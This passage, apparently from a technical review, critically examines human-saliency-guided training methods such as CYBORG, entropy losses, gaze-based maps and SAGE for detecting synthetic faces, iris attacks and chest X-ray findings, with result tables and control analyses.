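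Boyd and colleagues kept only the markings that came with correct answers, but many of those answers may have been lucky guesses. If people either recognised the fake or guessed at random, an accuracy of 69% would mean that they recognised it in 38% of pairs and guessed in the other 62%, getting half of those right. About 45% of the markings kept would then have come with a lucky guess. Averaging the markings for each picture gave maps for 1,821 faces, mostly highlighting the eyes, nose and mouth.

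Boyd, Bowyer and Czajka (2021) collected the iris markings for *Human-Aided Saliency Maps Improve Generalization of Deep Learning*. They asked 150 people with no special training to classify pictures of irises and highlight at least five regions in each. These people recognised 98% of eyes photographed after death as abnormal, perhaps because metal retractors held the eyelids open. If so, the annotators were using a shortcut themselves, and some probably marked the retractors. Their answer for an abnormal iris also counted as correct if they chose any of the seven abnormal types, even the wrong one. They called 65% of textured contact lenses abnormal but named the right type for only 33%, so about half of the markings kept for these lenses support the wrong classification.

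### Generators the network had not seen

CYBORG adds the squared difference between the human map $H$ and the network's class activation map $A$ to the classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\lVert H-A\rVert^2-\alpha\log p .$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct class, and both maps run from 0 to 1. Boyd and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives the two parts equal weight. They chose class activation maps over Grad-CAM because class activation maps need only a forward pass.

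The training fakes came from SREFI, which blends parts of real faces, and from StyleGAN2, a neural network that generates faces. The test used 100,000 real faces and 100,000 fakes from each of six generators. The table gives the AUC for telling fakes from real faces, averaged over ten runs, where 0.5 is chance. "7× data" means ordinary training on seven times as many pictures from the same sources.

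| Generator | DenseNet: ordinary | DenseNet: CYBORG | DenseNet: 7× data | Xception: ordinary | Xception: CYBORG | Xception: 7× data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 0.580 | 0.702 | 0.601 | 0.740 | 0.725 | 0.616 |
| StyleGAN | 0.563 | 0.645 | 0.629 | 0.704 | 0.754 | 0.586 |
| StyleGAN2 | 0.529 | 0.704 | 0.716 | 0.826 | 0.873 | 0.710 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | 0.528 | 0.705 | 0.714 | 0.818 | 0.868 | 0.699 |
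| StyleGAN3 | 0.489 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 0.701 | 0.771 | 0.500 |
| StarGANv2 | 0.403 | 0.513 | 0.358 | 0.431 | 0.473 | 0.366 |

CYBORG usually helped, but the networks still detected images from some generators poorly. The paper describes all six generators as unseen in training, but the training data included StyleGAN2 images. Training on extra data worked better than CYBORG only on StyleGAN2 and its close variant StyleGAN2-ADA, and only for DenseNet and ResNet. More images from the same sources apparently helped these networks recognize images from a generator they had already seen, while CYBORG's gains extended to more generators.

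Ordinary training may have done so badly because the network learned to label Flickr-like pictures as fake. All the real training faces came from one research collection, whereas StyleGAN2 had learned from Flickr photographs. This shortcut would fail on the test set, where 70,000 of the 100,000 real faces came from Flickr. Markings around the eyes and mouth might discourage it by drawing the network away from backgrounds and hair, but the study did not test that.

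In *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024) extended the method to irises and to chest X-rays, using radiologists' gaze for the X-rays. They tried several measures of the distance between maps and tuned $\alpha$ for each network and task. Ordinary training needed 2.4 to 2.6 times as many pictures to match CYBORG on irises and 5.3 to 6.1 times as many on X-rays. On faces, ten times as many were not enough. The iris test mostly used new pictures of attack types already seen in training, with only 81 of its 7,101 attack pictures showing a type missing from training.

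### Replacing the human maps

The 2024 study also replaced the human maps with random noise, with inverted human maps, and with a smooth blob in the middle of every picture. In a further comparison, a segmentation program outlined the whole face, iris or chest. These are AUCs averaged over ten runs:

| Task and network | Ordinary | Noise | Inverted | Central blob | Segmentation | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
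| Faces, DenseNet | 0.528 | 0.559 | 0.460 | 0.754 | 0.615 | 0.714 |
| Faces, ResNet | 0.526 | 0.598 | 0.554 | 0.695 | 0.565 | 0.669 |
| Faces, Inception | 0.555 | 0.675 | 0.662 | 0.738 | 0.581 | 0.704 |
| Irises, DenseNet | 0.881 | 0.889 | 0.823 | 0.848 | 0.900 | 0.929 |
| Irises, ResNet | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.897 | 0.921 |
| Irises, Inception | 0.877 | 0.879 | 0.823 | 0.867 | 0.894 | 0.917 |
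| X-rays, DenseNet | 0.734 | 0.699 | 0.444 | 0.726 | 0.739 | 0.762 |
| X-rays, ResNet | 0.733 | 0.725 | 0.581 | 0.734 | 0.741 | 0.755 |
| X-rays, Inception | 0.737 | 0.725 | 0.470 | 0.743 | 0.744 | 0.753 |

On faces, the blob beat the human maps for all three networks. Boyd and colleagues explain that the faces were aligned and cropped, so the blob covered roughly the region that people marked on average. That is plausible, but it also means that the networks did not need annotations specific to each face. A finer segmentation of the eyes, eyebrows, nose, mouth and ears scored between 0.639 and 0.675, also below the blob.

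Random noise produced about 80% of the human maps' gain for Inception, half for ResNet and a sixth for DenseNet. Boyd and colleagues write that inverted maps did worse than ordinary training, but on faces only DenseNet did worse with them.

The human maps did best on irises and X-rays, where noise and the blob helped little or not at all. This is good evidence that the content of the annotations mattered for these tasks. The comparison may somewhat favor the human maps, because Boyd and colleagues describe tuning the loss for human maps and segmentation masks but not for the other replacements.

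### Concentrating the map without saying where

A separate experiment on the same faces shows how far regularisation alone can go. Piland, Czajka and Sweet (2023), in *Improving Model's Focus Improves Performance of Deep Learning-Based Synthetic Face Detectors*, noticed that CYBORG makes class activation maps more concentrated. They measured this with entropy. If a map's cells $a_i$ add up to 1, then

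$$E=-\sum_i a_i\log a_i .$$

A map spread evenly over all 49 cells has an entropy of $\log 49\approx 3.89$, and a map with everything in one cell has an entropy of 0. Ordinary training produced maps with an entropy of about 3.65, equivalent to an even spread over 38 cells. CYBORG's maps had an entropy of 3.30, or 27 cells, and the human maps averaged 3.0, or about 20 cells.

They then trained DenseNets to concentrate their maps, without specifying any location:

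| Added loss | AUC on the face test |
|---|---|
| None | 0.561 |
| CYBORG | 0.636 |
| Match the average entropy of the human maps | 0.710 |
| Minimise the logarithm of the entropy | 0.731 |
| Minimise the entropy | 0.758 |
| CYBORG and log-entropy together | 0.775 |

All three losses that don't use locations beat CYBORG. Adding CYBORG to the log-entropy loss raised the AUC by 0.044, so the human maps may still help. But the combination was only 0.017 better than minimising entropy alone, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors over ten runs. CYBORG might have done better with tuning, as it did in the 2024 study, where DenseNet reached 0.714.

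Better accuracy on unfamiliar generators is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the regions people marked. An extra loss can help without the right annotations, as it did with HINT's random maps in question answering. Random noise also helped on faces even though it is spread over the picture, so concentration is not the whole explanation.

### Hand markings or gaze

The iris results depend on the test, although they looked like better evidence for human annotations. In *VISER*, Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026) trained DenseNets on the same hand markings, leaving out one type of attack at a time, then tested them on that type. They set each network's threshold so that it wrongly rejected 1% of real irises, and measured the share of attacks it missed. The table gives averages over seven attack types, with twelve runs for each.

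| Target map | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 77.8% |
| Iris segmentation | 78.9% |
| Hand markings, three levels of blur | 78.9% to 80.3% |
| Gaze, four versions | 67.1% to 69.5% |

On average, gaze data helped against unfamiliar attacks, but hand markings didn't. Gaze helped most when Dowling and colleagues used only people's first impressions and removed stray fixations. With that version, the share of printouts missed fell from 55% to 19%. The share of printed pictures of contact lenses missed rose from 23% to 39%, though not statistically significantly. The attack types differ so much that the pooled estimate for this version has a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 93%.

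Concentration doesn't easily explain why gaze worked better, because one version of the hand markings had the same average entropy as the gaze maps and still missed 78.9%. Dowling and colleagues suggest that people who had to mark five regions may have added unimportant ones to reach five. They also suspect that deliberate marking misses subtle textures that the eyes pick up. But the gaze data came from both experts and non-experts, while the hand markings came only from non-experts, so expertise could explain part of the difference. The study also had no control using gaze from other pictures.

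### When two classes compete

A network that sorts pictures into real and fake has a class activation map for each class, and CYBORG trains only the map for the correct class. In networks such as DenseNet, each class score is the average of its map plus a constant. The decision depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the map that CYBORG does not train affects it as much as the one it does.

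A variation on the four-cell network shows what can go wrong. Suppose people marked the top left cell. One channel is 1 there in every picture and has a weight of 3 for both classes. Another channel is 1 at the bottom right whenever a shortcut gives away a fake, and has a weight of 0 for "fake" and $-4$ for "real". The constant is 0 for "fake" and 0.5 for "real". For a fake picture with the shortcut, the maps are

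$$A_{\text{fake}}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_{\text{real}}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&-4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The scores are 0.75 for "fake" and $-0.25+0.5=0.25$ for "real", so the network classifies the picture as fake. In a real picture the shortcut is absent, both maps have a 3 at the top left, and the scores are 1.25 for "real" and 0.75 for "fake". CYBORG's map loss is zero because the map for the correct class matches the annotation in both pictures, yet the shortcut alone determines the classification. Subtracting the "real" map from the "fake" map shows this, because only a 4 at the bottom right remains.

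Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, propose three losses that involve both maps. Write $t$ for the map of the correct class, $f$ for the map of the other class and $d$ for their difference, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For the difference, the rescaling comes after the subtraction. The additions to the classification loss are

$$\text{Difference: } \lVert H-d\rVert^2$$

$$\text{Per-class: } \lVert H-t\rVert^2+\lVert(1-H)-f\rVert^2$$

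$$\text{Contrast: } \lVert H-t\rVert^2+\lVert(1-t)-f\rVert^2 .$$

The contrast loss lets the network depart more from the human map, since the second map only has to be the opposite of the first.

These losses close the gap in the example but leave another. If the per-class loss is zero, the maps before rescaling must have the form $aH+b$ and $c(1-H)+e$, with $a$ and $c$ positive. Their difference is

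$$(a+c)H+(b-c-e).$$

The part with $H$ follows the annotation, but the rest is the same in every cell of a picture and can vary between pictures. So a shortcut that affects every cell equally, such as an overall tint, could still determine the answer.

Piland and colleagues trained ten DenseNets per method on 1,828 chest X-rays, on irises with one attack type left out, and on the CYBORG faces. The AUCs are:

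| Task | CYBORG | Difference | Per-class | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.866 | 0.857 | 0.856 | 0.855 |
| Irises | 0.786 | 0.770 | 0.752 | 0.790 |
| Faces | 0.602 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.609 |

The new losses substantially improved results only on faces, and made the X-ray results slightly worse. With the difference loss, results on faces improved for the StyleGAN family, for example rising from 0.713 to 0.804 on StyleGAN2, but fell for ProGAN and StarGAN. The contrast loss did better than CYBORG on all seven iris attacks, but by at most 0.006, which is smaller than either method's standard deviation between runs (0.014 to 0.062). The study didn't repeat the training with wrong annotations, so the gain on faces could again come from regularisation.

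They also trained networks to highlight the edges of pictures, as Heo and colleagues did. In six example pictures, the difference between the maps showed more plausible features, such as the area around the eyes, than the correct class's map did. That fits the algebra, but they did not remove those regions to check whether they mattered.

### Steering internal features instead

*SAGE* (Crum, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) argues against training on heatmaps because they are too coarse, too easy to manipulate and too uncertain a guide to how a model works. Its method instead compares the network's responses to four versions of a picture: the original, one with only the unmarked regions blurred, one with only the marked regions blurred, and one blurred all over. It compares internal activations, as ActDiff does, and also class scores.

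Let $z$ be the activations just before the classifier for the original picture, and $z_m$, $z_u$ and $z_b$ those for the versions with only the marked regions sharp, only the unmarked regions sharp, and nothing sharp. With $c$ for cosine distance, the main part of the loss on activations is

$$\max\{c(z,z_m)-c(z,z_u)+c(z,z_b),\,0\}.$$

The loss reaches zero only if the picture with sharp marked regions is closer to the original than the picture with sharp unmarked regions is, by at least the distance between the original and the fully blurred picture. A mirrored term uses the fully blurred picture as the reference instead. Two more terms penalize differences in class probabilities between the original and the version with sharp marked regions, and between the fully blurred picture and the version with blurred marked regions.

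This fits the definition of use better than a heatmap loss does, because it changes regions and measures the network's response. But a network that ignores fine detail everywhere would also have zero loss, whatever people had marked, because blurring would change nothing and all the distances would be zero. SAGE may therefore work partly by discouraging reliance on fine detail.

Crum and colleagues ran a control with inverted maps. The table gives AUCs for ResNet-50, averaged over five runs.

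| Task | Ordinary | CYBORG | CYBORG, inverted | SAGE | SAGE, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irises | 0.878 | 0.886 | 0.888 | 0.945 | 0.906 |
| Faces | 0.487 | 0.531 | 0.525 | 0.587 | 0.577 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.832 | 0.840 | 0.836 | 0.850 | 0.836 |

SAGE scored highest on all three tasks with this network. With DenseNet, SAGE beat CYBORG on irises (0.920 against 0.895), but CYBORG did better on faces (0.617 against 0.584) and slightly better on X-rays. With Swin, a transformer, SAGE improved on ordinary training for irises and X-rays but not for faces.

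Crum and colleagues take the drop with inverted maps as evidence that SAGE works by guidance and not purely by regularisation. That is reasonable for irises, where more than half the gain disappeared. On faces, about 90% of the gain remained when the loss favoured the regions people had not marked. Those regions may also contain useful traces of the generator, but the gain on faces hardly depended on which regions people had marked.

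CYBORG's results with inverted maps also conflict with those from 2024. On the same iris benchmark, inversion lowered ResNet's AUC to 0.830 in the 2024 study but left it at 0.888 here. The 2024 study had tuned the form and weight of the loss, so the result of this control may depend on how strongly the loss constrains the map.

None of these studies reports how much the trained networks' predictions on new pictures depend on the marked regions. SAGE already makes the kind of pictures needed to test this. With markings for some held-out faces, researchers could blur the marked regions and, separately, unmarked regions of the same size, then compare how much the predictions of an ordinary network and a guided one change.
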